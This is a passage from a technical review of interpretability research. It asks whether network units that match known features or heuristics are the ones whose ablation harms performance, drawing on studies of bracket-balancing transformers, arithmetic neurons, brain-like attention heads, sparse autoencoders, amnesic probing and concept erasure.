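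OOD inputs may also be unfamiliar in ways unrelated to the shortcut. Biographies of male nurses are ordinary biographies, so the balanced set in SHIFT mostly changes how often gender and profession go together. But the bracket models never trained on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Ablation adds unfamiliar activations to these unfamiliar inputs, and a network may tolerate either one alone but fail when they are combined, so a large OOD drop could reflect general fragility.

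The best control is to measure the excess drop on both kinds of data and compare them:

E_OOD(G) − E_ID(G),

where E_ID is the excess drop in distribution. Suppose removing a group costs 3 points in distribution and 24 OOD. This looks like a mechanism that matters eight times as much on new data. But if random groups of the same size cost 1 point in distribution and 20 OOD, the excess drops are only 2 and 4 points, and most of the increase comes from fragility. A group that costs 2 points in distribution and 60 OOD has excess drops of 1 and 40, which fragility can't easily explain.

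The random groups should match the tested group's activity on OOD inputs as well as on familiar ones, because a group that has low activity on the training data may become very active on new data. For the same reason, mean ablation on OOD inputs should use averages over those inputs, not over the training data.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule and suppress it

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* is the main challenge to treating OOD ablation as the better guide. The researchers trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly balanced. Every training string was either balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could answer perfectly by checking the nesting, which is the correct rule, or by only comparing the two counts. The OOD test used 1,000 strings with equal counts in an improper order, for which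 only the nesting rule gives the correct answer, "no".

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution, but their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy varied widely. Of the 270 models, 66 got every OOD string wrong, as the counting rule would, and 28 got at least 90% right. For those 66 models, ablation could only raise OOD accuracy or leave it at zero.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that seemed to track nesting. At the end of a string, each head in a transformer gives every earlier position a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. A position violates the nesting rule if the string has had more closing than opening brackets by that point. The researchers counted a head as hierarchical if its weights clearly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

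Hierarchical heads found on familiar strings predicted how a model would treat unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% OOD, and 68% of the models that scored above 50% had one. The training settings were better than the heads at predicting which rule a model followed when the predictor had been fitted to other models with the same settings. Given one model that followed the nesting rule and one that didn't, a predictor using the settings ranked them correctly 95% of the time, compared with 85% for one using the heads. When the settings were new to the predictor, these figures fell to 54%, little better than chance, for the settings and 73% for the heads. The heads therefore provide some information about what each model learned, beyond how the researchers trained it.

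To find out whether the models used these patterns, the researchers made every head in a model weight all earlier positions equally. This lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, which always give more weight to violations. But it raised OOD accuracy in models with sign-matching heads, which favour violations only if the string ends on one and otherwise favour the other positions. Both types of hierarchical head were associated with the nesting rule about equally often, but the sign-matching pattern made models less likely to follow it. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

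The rise in accuracy appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the main predictions, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. This is partly because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations OOD. Heads classified on OOD strings also predicted the nesting rule, so the claim that a pattern can predict a rule and suppress it still holds, but it doesn't describe most of the heads used to make the predictions from familiar data.

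Flattening all the heads at once also doesn't isolate the hierarchical ones. The researchers chose this method to apply the same intervention to every model, and they found weaker effects in the same directions when they ablated one head at a time. The correct answer for every OOD string is "no", so an ablation could raise a model's score merely by making it more likely to answer "no", and this problem is harder to rule out. Accuracy on familiar strings, half of which need a "yes", fell by only 0.6 points on average, so the ablation can't have pushed the models strongly towards "no" on those strings. It might still have done so on unfamiliar strings, where the models may be less certain.

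The small drop on familiar strings is also relevant to the first premise. The effects of ablation on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24. The researchers suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones, and OOD tests are meant to avoid this masking. However, the low correlation may exaggerate the difference. With 1,000 test strings, a drop of 0.6 points has a sampling error of at least about a quarter of a point, and this noise would weaken the correlation even if the true effects matched closely.

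In a second setting, ablation had almost no effect. The researchers studied 79 transformers that turned sentences into questions, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, "does" in this example. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives the same result on all the training sentences but would move "doesn't" here. In 59 of the models, at least one head in the first three layers consistently attended to the main auxiliary, and these models tended to follow the correct rule out of distribution.

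Ablating those heads changed out-of-distribution accuracy by an average of +0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +0.9) when their attention was replaced with the average attention pattern, and by −0.7 points (−2.0 to +0.4) when it was replaced with equal weights. These intervals rule out a large average effect. All 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. Other heads may have performed the same function, or the pattern may have been a by-product of learning the rule.

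### Predicting what a model will do

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal tests in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks such as symbol manipulation, factual recall and instruction following. One method used interventions to check whether the model had computed a key intermediate variable. The other read the variable's value from the part of the model where interventions had shown it to matter. Both methods worked well in distribution, and they outperformed methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role when tested out of distribution.

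The bracket study used a feature of each model to predict which rule the model would follow, and a by-product of training can be useful for that. Huang and colleagues instead predicted which individual answers a given model would get right, which depends on the information the model uses for each input. The toy network with b = 1.2 shows why a causal feature should be better at predicting individual answers. In distribution, C matches 95% of the network's answers and S matches all of them, so both look like good predictors. Out of distribution, S still matches every answer, but C matches only half.

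In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared 48 image classifiers. They trained each on several styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested it on a style left out of its training. For each class and training style, they extracted a circuit, the small network of units and connections that produces the model's predictions for that class. A model's circuit alignment score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. A model with a high score recognises dogs in much the same way in photographs and cartoons, but recognises horses in a different way.

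The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the new style, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images from the training styles and 0.58 for the best of three standard measures for comparing activations. The 0.58 is less informative than it looks, because Banerjee and colleagues applied those three measures to numerical summaries of the circuits instead of the original activations. They prove that rankings by the score become more stable as the number of styles grows, but they assume that the score is linked to out-of-distribution accuracy, and they check this assumption on the same kinds of models. The score describes a whole model, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show which group of units to remove, or whether removing it would raise or lower accuracy.

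## Studies that measured alignment and ablation damage on the same units

Running both tests on the same unit or group can give four results. The toy network and its variants provide an example of each, if the list of known heuristics contains the core feature c and the shortcut s:

| | Ablation lowers accuracy | Ablation has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a known heuristic | Group C, which outputs c | Group S when b = 0.5, which outputs s but never changes an answer |
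| Matches no known heuristic | A group that outputs a random sign u, which the network needs in order to decode another group's cu | A group that outputs noise, which the next layer ignores |

Finding units of all four kinds doesn't show whether alignment predicts importance. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 units in a layer are aligned with a heuristic and 100 are important to the network. If the two properties are unrelated, about 20 units will have both, 180 will only be aligned, 80 will only be important and 720 will have neither. If 60 of the aligned units are important instead, an aligned unit is three times as likely to be important as an average unit (30% against 10%), a ratio known as the lift. The other 140 aligned units are still unimportant, so researchers could truthfully report from the same data that alignment predicts importance or that most aligned units are unimportant.

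The way researchers select units also limits what they can find. If they keep only units with a large causal effect and then look for matching heuristics, they miss aligned units that have little effect. Selecting only units that match a feature leaves out units that have a large effect but match no feature.

### Arithmetic neurons

The best evidence for units that are both aligned and important comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues gave a language model a problem such as "226 − 68 =". They measured a neuron's importance by replacing its activation with its value on a different problem and recording how far the output moved from the first answer towards the second. For each of the four operations, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each of 16 later layers of Llama3-8B, about 1.5% of each layer. They then checked these neurons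 for heuristics and found that 91% matched at least one.

Setting all the neurons matched to one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy on the problems that heuristic covers by 29 points on average, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems, which suggests that the neurons help with the covered problems in particular and don't just support the model in general.

Accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons fail to fire on problems they should cover, and because several heuristics support each answer. In another experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a given problem, which did much more damage than removing the same number from heuristics that don't apply. In the model Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer left almost no correct answers. The heuristics are therefore partly redundant, and testing them one at a time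 understates how much the model depends on them together.

The researchers selected the neurons for their causal effect, so the results don't show how many other neurons match a heuristic but have no such effect. The two tests also overlap for heuristics about the result. The matching score for these heuristics multiplies a neuron's activation by how strongly its output weights promote the correct answer, so it already includes part of the neuron's effect.

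The number of matching neurons was a poor guide to performance. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. The total support for the correct answer from those neurons was slightly stronger on the problems the model got right.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested three Llama-3 models on the same problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The researchers found the most important neurons for each form separately and kept those that appeared on all three lists. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with averages quickly destroyed performance, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. The researchers also left the shared neurons intact and replaced the activations of all the others in the later layers with averages.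 For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the signal for the correct answer.

When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The shared neurons clearly carry enough information to determine the answer. But the copied activations come from a run that produced the right answer, so neurons that only pass the answer along would correct the errors just as well.

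The heuristic labels test more directly whether neurons keep their role. A neuron can match several families of heuristic, such as ranges and remainders. The families that a neuron matched in any two forms overlapped by 75% on average (families in common divided by all families found), well above chance. But only 31% of neurons matched exactly the same families in all three forms, ranging from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. The neurons' roles are similar across forms, but "form-invariant" is too strong a description.

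### The dispute over selective units

Doubts about aligned units go back to research on image classifiers. A unit's class selectivity compares its average activation x̄ₖ on images of one class with its average x̄ₒ on all other images:

(x̄ₖ − x̄ₒ)/(x̄ₖ + x̄ₒ).

A unit's selectivity for the class that activates it most ranges from 0 to 1. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) summarises experiments in which Morcos and colleagues removed units and found little relationship between a unit's selectivity and how much overall accuracy fell without it.

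Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, partly disagreed. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that selectivity helps predict damage to individual classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

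Their measure of damage is the largest loss among 365 classes, each tested on only 200 images. Chance might produce some large losses, but it wouldn't explain why the damaged classes were places where beds matter. Still, the relationship between selectivity and the largest class loss is modest. Barrett and colleagues put the correlation at about −0.22 (r² of 0.05), with losses counted as negative numbers. They note that some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

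Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested groups of units in four image classifiers. They divided the units in each layer into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for a class and their overall activity. For each group, they trained a probe to recognise the class from those units, then set the units to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

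The probes identified the class well from groups that responded strongly to it, and also from groups that responded much more to everything else. Removing the second kind of group, however, had no effect on recognition of the class. In AlexNet and VGG16, few groups affected recognition when removed, apart from the one that was both most selective and most active. In MobileNetV2, removing highly active groups consistently affected recognition, which suggests that some units can be important without being aligned with the class.

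Zero ablation may explain part of this pattern, because it tends to do more damage when it silences very active units, whatever they encode.

### Attention heads that resemble brain activity

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, asked whether the attention heads that most resemble human brain activity are the ones a language model needs. People and models completed sequences that followed one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers took electrical signals recorded over the front of the scalp as people looked at the symbols, averaged them for each pattern, and calculated how much the averages differed between each of the 28 pairs of patterns. They did the same with each head's output. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. This alignment is looser than a match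 with a heuristic, because the brain signal may reflect attention or difficulty as well as reasoning.

One study measured each attention head's importance by scrambling the pattern in a prompt, restoring that head's output from intact prompts, and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this patching score and the head's brain score averaged 0.017, and the highest for any model was 0.077.

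A rank correlation near zero can hide a real relationship when few heads matter. Suppose that only 2% of heads are important and that all of them have above-average brain scores. If the importance ranks of the other 98% are just noise, the rank correlation is about 0.03. Removing heads in order of each score is therefore a better test. The table gives the largest average loss of accuracy beyond that caused by removing the same number of random heads:

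| Order of removal | Largest excess loss (points) | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |

The concept score measures how consistently a head's output distinguishes the eight patterns, whether the symbols are English words, German words or other characters. It is the closest of the three measures to alignment with a known feature, and removing the heads that rank highest on it clearly did damage. Removing brain-like heads did less damage, but still more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The paper's subtitle, "Not the ones that compute", is therefore too strong for brain-like heads as a whole.

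The patching score selects heads for their causal effect, so 42.6 points is closer to an upper bound than to a fair comparison. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 heads in this order lowered accuracy on four-option questions from 71.5% to zero. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have been systematically choosing wrong options or giving answers that weren't among the options. Some of this damage may come from the model losing the ability to answer in the right format.

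Novelty heads, as Pinier and colleagues call heads that attend mainly to a symbol appearing only once in the sequence, are the clearest case of units that align with human behavior but are not important to the model. In all 17 models, these heads attended to the symbols that people looked at longest, with an average correlation of 0.37. Yet removing them was never more than 0.3 points worse than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads, about 16% of the model's heads, lowered accuracy only to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%.

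Novelty heads made up 44% of the 20 most brain-like heads in each model and 47% of all heads, so they don't explain why brain scores are such a weak guide. Their match with human gaze is also hard to interpret, because in five of the eight patterns the symbol that appears only once is also the correct answer. The correlation with gaze averaged 0.47 on those five patterns and 0.12 on the other three. People and novelty heads may both be attending to the answer, which the causally important heads also attended to.

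Heads that attend to repeated symbols gave a different result. Removing 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads with 100% accuracy.

The random sets in these experiments were not matched by layer, so some of the differences may reflect which layers the heads are in. The human data are also limited to 28 comparisons, which aren't independent and come from one average signal. Another brain signal might pick out different heads.

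### Autoencoder features that match but never fire

Importance is easier to check when the true features are known. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into eight numbers. The network kept 22 features. Bal then trained two sparse autoencoders on the eight numbers, one good and one deliberately poor, and paired each of the 22 features with the autoencoder entry whose direction was most similar. Bal measured similarity by the cosine, ignoring its sign as is common, so identical or opposite directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. A score of 0.90 or more counted as a match.

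For each pair, Bal presented the feature alone, set the matching entry to zero, and divided the fall in the network's output for that feature by the average change in its other outputs. The median ratio was 169 in the good autoencoder and zero in the poor one. Across both autoencoders, the cosine correlated with the logarithm of the ratio at 0.657 (r² = 0.43). Better matches usually had more specific effects, but there were exceptions. One entry had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature but did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature.

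Bal's abstract states that up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold have no causal effect. This conflicts with the paper's own results. In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 pairs (77%) had no effect, but only one of the 17 passed the threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment under stricter controls on randomness, three of the 18 matches in the poor autoencoder (17%) and two of the 22 in the good one (9%) had no effect. The correlation was 0.859 in the good autoencoder and 0.471 in the poor one, but both figures exclude the entries that never fired, which are the worst failures.

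The two failures in the good autoencoder had cosines above 0.999. Each involved a pair of features that the small network stored in opposite directions, such as feature 1 and feature 8. The autoencoder learned one entry for the shared direction. An entry's activation can't be negative, so this one fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8, but its absolute cosine was nearly 1 with both. Keeping the sign, or correlating the entry's activations with each feature, would have exposed the mistake.

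When Bal forced the entry to a value in the opposite direction, the output for feature 8 rose, so the entry could still influence that output. Ablating it had shown no effect because it was already at zero. A zero effect from ablation can therefore mean that the unit had no activity to remove on the chosen inputs.

Bal also tested an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2-small on 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches never fired. These numbers are too small to show how common the problem is in language models, and the other results come from one researcher's artificial network.

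### Shared concepts and dependence on them

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied a different kind of alignment, between two runs of the same model. They had five language models answer questions from four datasets, first directly and then after writing out their reasoning. For each question, they measured how similar the active autoencoder features were in the two runs when the model answered. They then removed the features active in both runs from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

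Wang and colleagues split similarity and ablation effect at their medians. Units with above-median similarity had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% if the measures were unrelated. High similarity therefore raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% in relative terms (a lift of 1.08), and the correlation between the two yes/no measures is about 0.08.

Removing the shared features did nearly the most damage of any set of the same size, while removing random features active in only one run did almost none. The models therefore depended on the shared features, although the overall similarity between the runs correlated only weakly with how much. The correlation may be weak partly because similarity was high in general and varied little. Removing the most strongly active features did slightly more damage than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may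 matter partly because of how active they are.

### A detector without a unique location

A group of neurons can pass both tests without being the only place where the network does a job. Cavus and colleagues concluded this about "hallucination neurons", whose activity predicts made-up answers. They silenced nine of these neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, only 1.0 point less of a drop. In the medical version of the model, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while silencing random ones raised it by 1.8.

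Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because their significance test compares the silenced model with the intact one, not with a randomly silenced one. If the neurons caused made-up answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell, perhaps because the probe selects neurons that signal correct answers as well as those that signal made-up ones.

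The claim that the behaviour is located only in these neurons has even less support. Besides the close correlates and unstable selections already described, the choice of neurons depended heavily on the type of probe. When the researchers switched to a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most 25% of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. No neuron was selected on all three question sets.

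### Important units without a known heuristic

Some neurons are important without matching a known heuristic. For example, Nikankin and colleagues could find no recognisable pattern in 9% of the important neurons, or nearly 300 for each operation.

The figure is much higher in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026). The researchers looked for single units whose ablation changed whether a model solved an arithmetic problem or complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training. The units were individual numbers in a layer's output, and ablation replaced them with a baseline such as the mean. To save time, the researchers ablated large sets of units and searched further only within sets that might contain an important one. They found 1,749 important units across six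 combinations of model and task.

For each unit, they then searched for a rule, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", that predicted when ablating the unit would change the result. A language model proposed many of the rules, so the search could include ones the researchers hadn't thought of. Only 399 units, or 23%, had a rule whose predictions correlated at 0.70 or more with the actual changes on new inputs. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

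The other 77% can include units whose activations match a heuristic. The rules predict when ablating a unit changes the result, which depends on the rest of the network as well as on the unit. For example, a neuron might fire on every even number, but ablating it might change the answer only when no other neuron supports that answer. Its ablation effects would then not match the simple heuristic that describes its activations. Sovrano and colleagues also found that ablating the strongest units often changes the same answers, which can hide the contribution of weaker ones.

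### Telling the explanations apart

When the tests disagree, the reason may be redundancy, information that the network encodes but doesn't use, a heuristic missing from the list, or a faulty ablation. Each explanation predicts a different result in a further experiment:

| Result so far | Explanation | What a further experiment should show |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, no drop | Redundancy | Ablating the group with its backups costs more than the separate losses added together |
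| Aligned, no drop | Encoded but not used | No replacement changes the output, even with likely backups removed |
| Aligned, no drop | Faulty ablation | A drop appears with other replacement values or other inputs |
| Important, no match | Missing heuristic | The affected inputs share a property, and the group tracks it on new inputs |
| Important, no match | Faulty ablation | The drop disappears when the replacement preserves the group's average |

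If ablating an aligned group doesn't lower accuracy, the easiest first step is to check whether it changes the network's confidence. When groups A and B both output c, removing A leaves every answer the same but halves the sum A + B, whereas removing an unused group doesn't change the sum. This check misses backups that switch on only after the ablation, but recordings of later units can reveal them.

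The next step is to ablate likely backups too, starting with the units most closely correlated with the group. Cavus and colleagues propose a related control for hallucination neurons, but haven't run it yet. They would silence the neurons' close correlates instead and compare the effects. If the effects are the same, the selected neurons don't matter more than their correlates. Redundancy would be likely if silencing both sets together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

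The same approach could help explain the novelty heads. In five patterns, they attend to the same symbol as the causally important heads, which may therefore be able to compensate for their removal. An experiment could remove a few of the important heads, then test whether removing the novelty heads did more harm than before. It could not remove all the important heads, because too little accuracy would remain for any further loss to show. If the harm did not increase, it would be more likely that the model does not use the novelty heads, though another backup could still exist.

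When ablating a group hurts performance but the group matches no known heuristic, researchers should check the ablation before searching for new heuristics. A group that always outputs 4, which the next layer subtracts, can't correlate with any feature because its output never varies. Zero ablation would still cause a 50-point drop, as it did when group C output c + 4, and the drop could be mistaken for evidence of an unknown mechanism.

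If the drop remains under several replacements, the investigator can compare the inputs where the answer changed with those where it didn't. A property shared by the inputs where it changed suggests a missing heuristic, which needs testing on new inputs. If the damage also spreads to unrelated tasks, general disruption is more likely. Even damage spread evenly over one task doesn't rule out a specific function. In the variant where one group outputs u and another outputs cu, removing either group makes the network perform at chance on every input. Neither output matches a known feature, but their product matches c perfectly, so a search for missing heuristics should include combinations of groups.

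## Testing whether the aligned content is what the network uses

A group can pass both tests and still be mislabeled. In the toy network with b = 0.8, group C has an r² of 0.81 with the shortcut s in distribution, and removing the group lowers OOD accuracy by 50 points. An investigator could easily take it for a shortcut detector, although it outputs only the core feature c. To catch the mistake, the investigator would need an experiment that changes the feature the group supposedly encodes while holding everything else fixed, or one that holds that feature fixed while changing everything else.

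### Removing only what the heuristic predicts

The best straight-line prediction of C from s is 0.9s. Subtracting it from C on every input leaves c − 0.9s, which in distribution is uncorrelated with s and has only 19% of C's original variance. The table compares this edit with several others, using the fit from familiar inputs throughout.

| Edit | Sum whose sign is the answer | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy OOD |
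|---|---|---|---|
| None | c + 0.8s | 100% | 100% |
| Set C to zero | 0.8s | 95% | 50% |
| Subtract 0.9s from C | c − 0.1s | 100% | 100% |
| Replace C with 0.9s | 1.7s | 95% | 50% |
| Set S to zero | c | 100% | 100% |
| Subtract 0.9c from S | 0.28c + 0.8s | 95% | 50% |

Deleting 81% of C's variance causes no errors on either kind of data. Keeping that 81% and deleting the rest does as much damage as removing C altogether. The network therefore doesn't depend on C for the shortcut. Where the features agree, the subtraction halves the sum from 1.8 to 0.9, which makes the network less confident but no less accurate. An investigator who measured only confidence might mistake this for reliance on the shortcut.

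The last row shows how partial removal can mislead. Removing all of S does the network no harm, but subtracting only the part of S that c predicts makes the network follow the shortcut. The subtraction adds −0.72c to the sum, which cancels most of what C contributes. When removing part of a group does more harm than removing all of it, the edit itself is probably causing the damage.

### Amnesic probing

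Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied partial removal to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them. For a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe and removed the directions it used from BERT's activations. They then trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could do much better than guessing the most common class. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

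They added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the layers after the edit. If accuracy didn't recover, the edit had removed more than the property.

Erasing information about 12 coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Giving back the labels raised accuracy to 97.3%. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information left BERT's accuracy slightly higher than before. Across six properties, how well a probe could read a property had almost no relation to how much accuracy fell when it was erased.

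In that experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered the score by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. So the claim that BERT encodes phrase boundaries without using them is supported only when the words are visible.

The method of erasure also matters a great deal. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from activations that contain only 768 numbers. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but it fell to 12.3% with random directions, so most of the loss says little about grammar. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, calculated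 from the classes' average activations. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while changing the activations as little as possible. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing equally many random directions:

| Property erased | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |
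| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |

With the original method, random removal hurt performance more than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the gentler methods, all three properties clearly mattered. BERT seems to use part of speech, but erasing the coarse version lowers performance by 4 to 32 points across these experiments, so no single figure measures how much BERT relies on it.

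### Erasing one of two correlated features

Subtracting 0.9s from C requires the value of s for every input. *LEACE* (2023) calls this version "Oracle LEACE" and proves that it is the smallest edit that removes the correlation. The standard version learns an edit from labelled data and applies it without labels, which can change the result completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes/no feature. If group C is a single unit, it has only one direction, so erasing s with standard LEACE replaces C with its average. OOD accuracy then falls to 50%, and the investigator wrongly concludes that the network was using s.

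The outcome changes again if the researcher edits C and S together. LEACE can then get s from S, so it changes C to c − 0.9s and S to zero, and the network makes no errors. The result of erasure therefore depends on which units the researcher edits together.

He and colleagues prove that part of this problem is unavoidable. When a feature and the correct answer are correlated, no edit can remove all linear information about the feature, both overall and among inputs with the same answer, while keeping any linear information about the answer. In the toy network, for example, c − 0.9s is uncorrelated with s overall, but when c is +1 it equals 0.1 or 1.9 depending on s, so it reveals the shortcut perfectly among those inputs. Another method, SPLINCE, keeps the covariance between the activations and the answer, so by the same proof it must leave some information about the feature. *Operational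 Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares SPLINCE's constraints with those of LEACE.

He and colleagues found both kinds of failure in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube and the diagnosis often occur together. Using LEACE to erase the tube from an image model's activations made the diagnosis harder to read but left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative removes only the differences between inputs with the same answer, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis. In the toy network it would correctly leave C untouched, because C contains nothing about s beyond what can be inferred from c.

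All these edits target linear information. Later layers may still use the feature in a nonlinear form, so a small drop after erasure is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the feature than a large drop is that it does.

### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a group's activations with those from a second input, the source, and checks whether the network gives a particular new answer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that supposedly represents years. A model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron doesn't determine the year. If the answer changes to something else, the swap has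 probably disrupted another process. Counterfactual ablation can make the same edit, but it counts all errors, whereas an interchange intervention counts only the answers predicted by the hypothesis.

How much the test can reveal depends on the choice of source inputs. In the toy network, the answer always follows the value of c in the source. An investigator who believes that C carries the shortcut expects the answer to follow s instead. On familiar inputs, that prediction is right in 95% of swaps because c and s agree in 95% of sources, but it is wrong whenever they disagree. The investigator should also leave out pairs for which the swap shouldn't change the answer. In half of all random pairs, the two inputs have the same answer, so even a swap that does nothing would score 50%.

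A swap transfers everything in the group, including content that the hypothesis doesn't mention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore edited one attribute at a time. They used GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". For each name, they calculated how the average activation on prompts where that name is the answer differs from the overall average. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, they subtracted Mary's difference and added Mike's. They checked whether the model predicted the same word as it did when given the actual activations from a prompt in which only that name had changed. They also measured how much of the activation an edit replaced, since overwriting everything would produce the right answer without isolating the name.

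Huang and colleagues used both observation and intervention to evaluate explanations that GPT-4 had written for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each explanation already had a score, the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. They sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On new sentences, only 64% of phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56 and had almost no relation to the original score. The original score used only ten text samples per neuron, so it could easily miss phrases that fitted the explanation but didn't activate the neuron.

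For the intervention, the researchers chose tasks that depend on a known concept, such as putting a verb in the past tense or naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, swapped the top few per cent, and measured how often the answer changed as predicted. These neurons did no better than random ones on most tasks. They did better on tasks involving numbers, but still far worse than neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept in the test inputs. Swapping the 20% of first-layer neurons with the highest correlations produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

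Huang and colleagues' results are discouraging for written explanations but fairly encouraging for alignment, if researchers measure it on the inputs where they intervene. But the effect required hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed an answer on any task. Swapping first-layer neurons that respond to a word may also do little more than swap the word, which wouldn't show that the network uses the concept to compute anything.

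Partial swaps can also activate a dormant pathway that has no effect on normal inputs. Suppose a network answers with the sign of C + 3Q, where unit C outputs c and unit Q always outputs zero. Another unit, D, also outputs c but has no effect on the answer. An investigator finds that D + Q matches c perfectly and swaps only that sum, dividing any change equally between the two units. If c is −1 in the original input and +1 in the source, the sum must rise by 2, so D rises from −1 to 0 and Q from 0 to 1. The network then computes −1 + 3 = 2 and its answer changes to +1, as predicted. The same happens in the other direction, so the pair passes every swap even though neither unit affects the answer on normal inputs.

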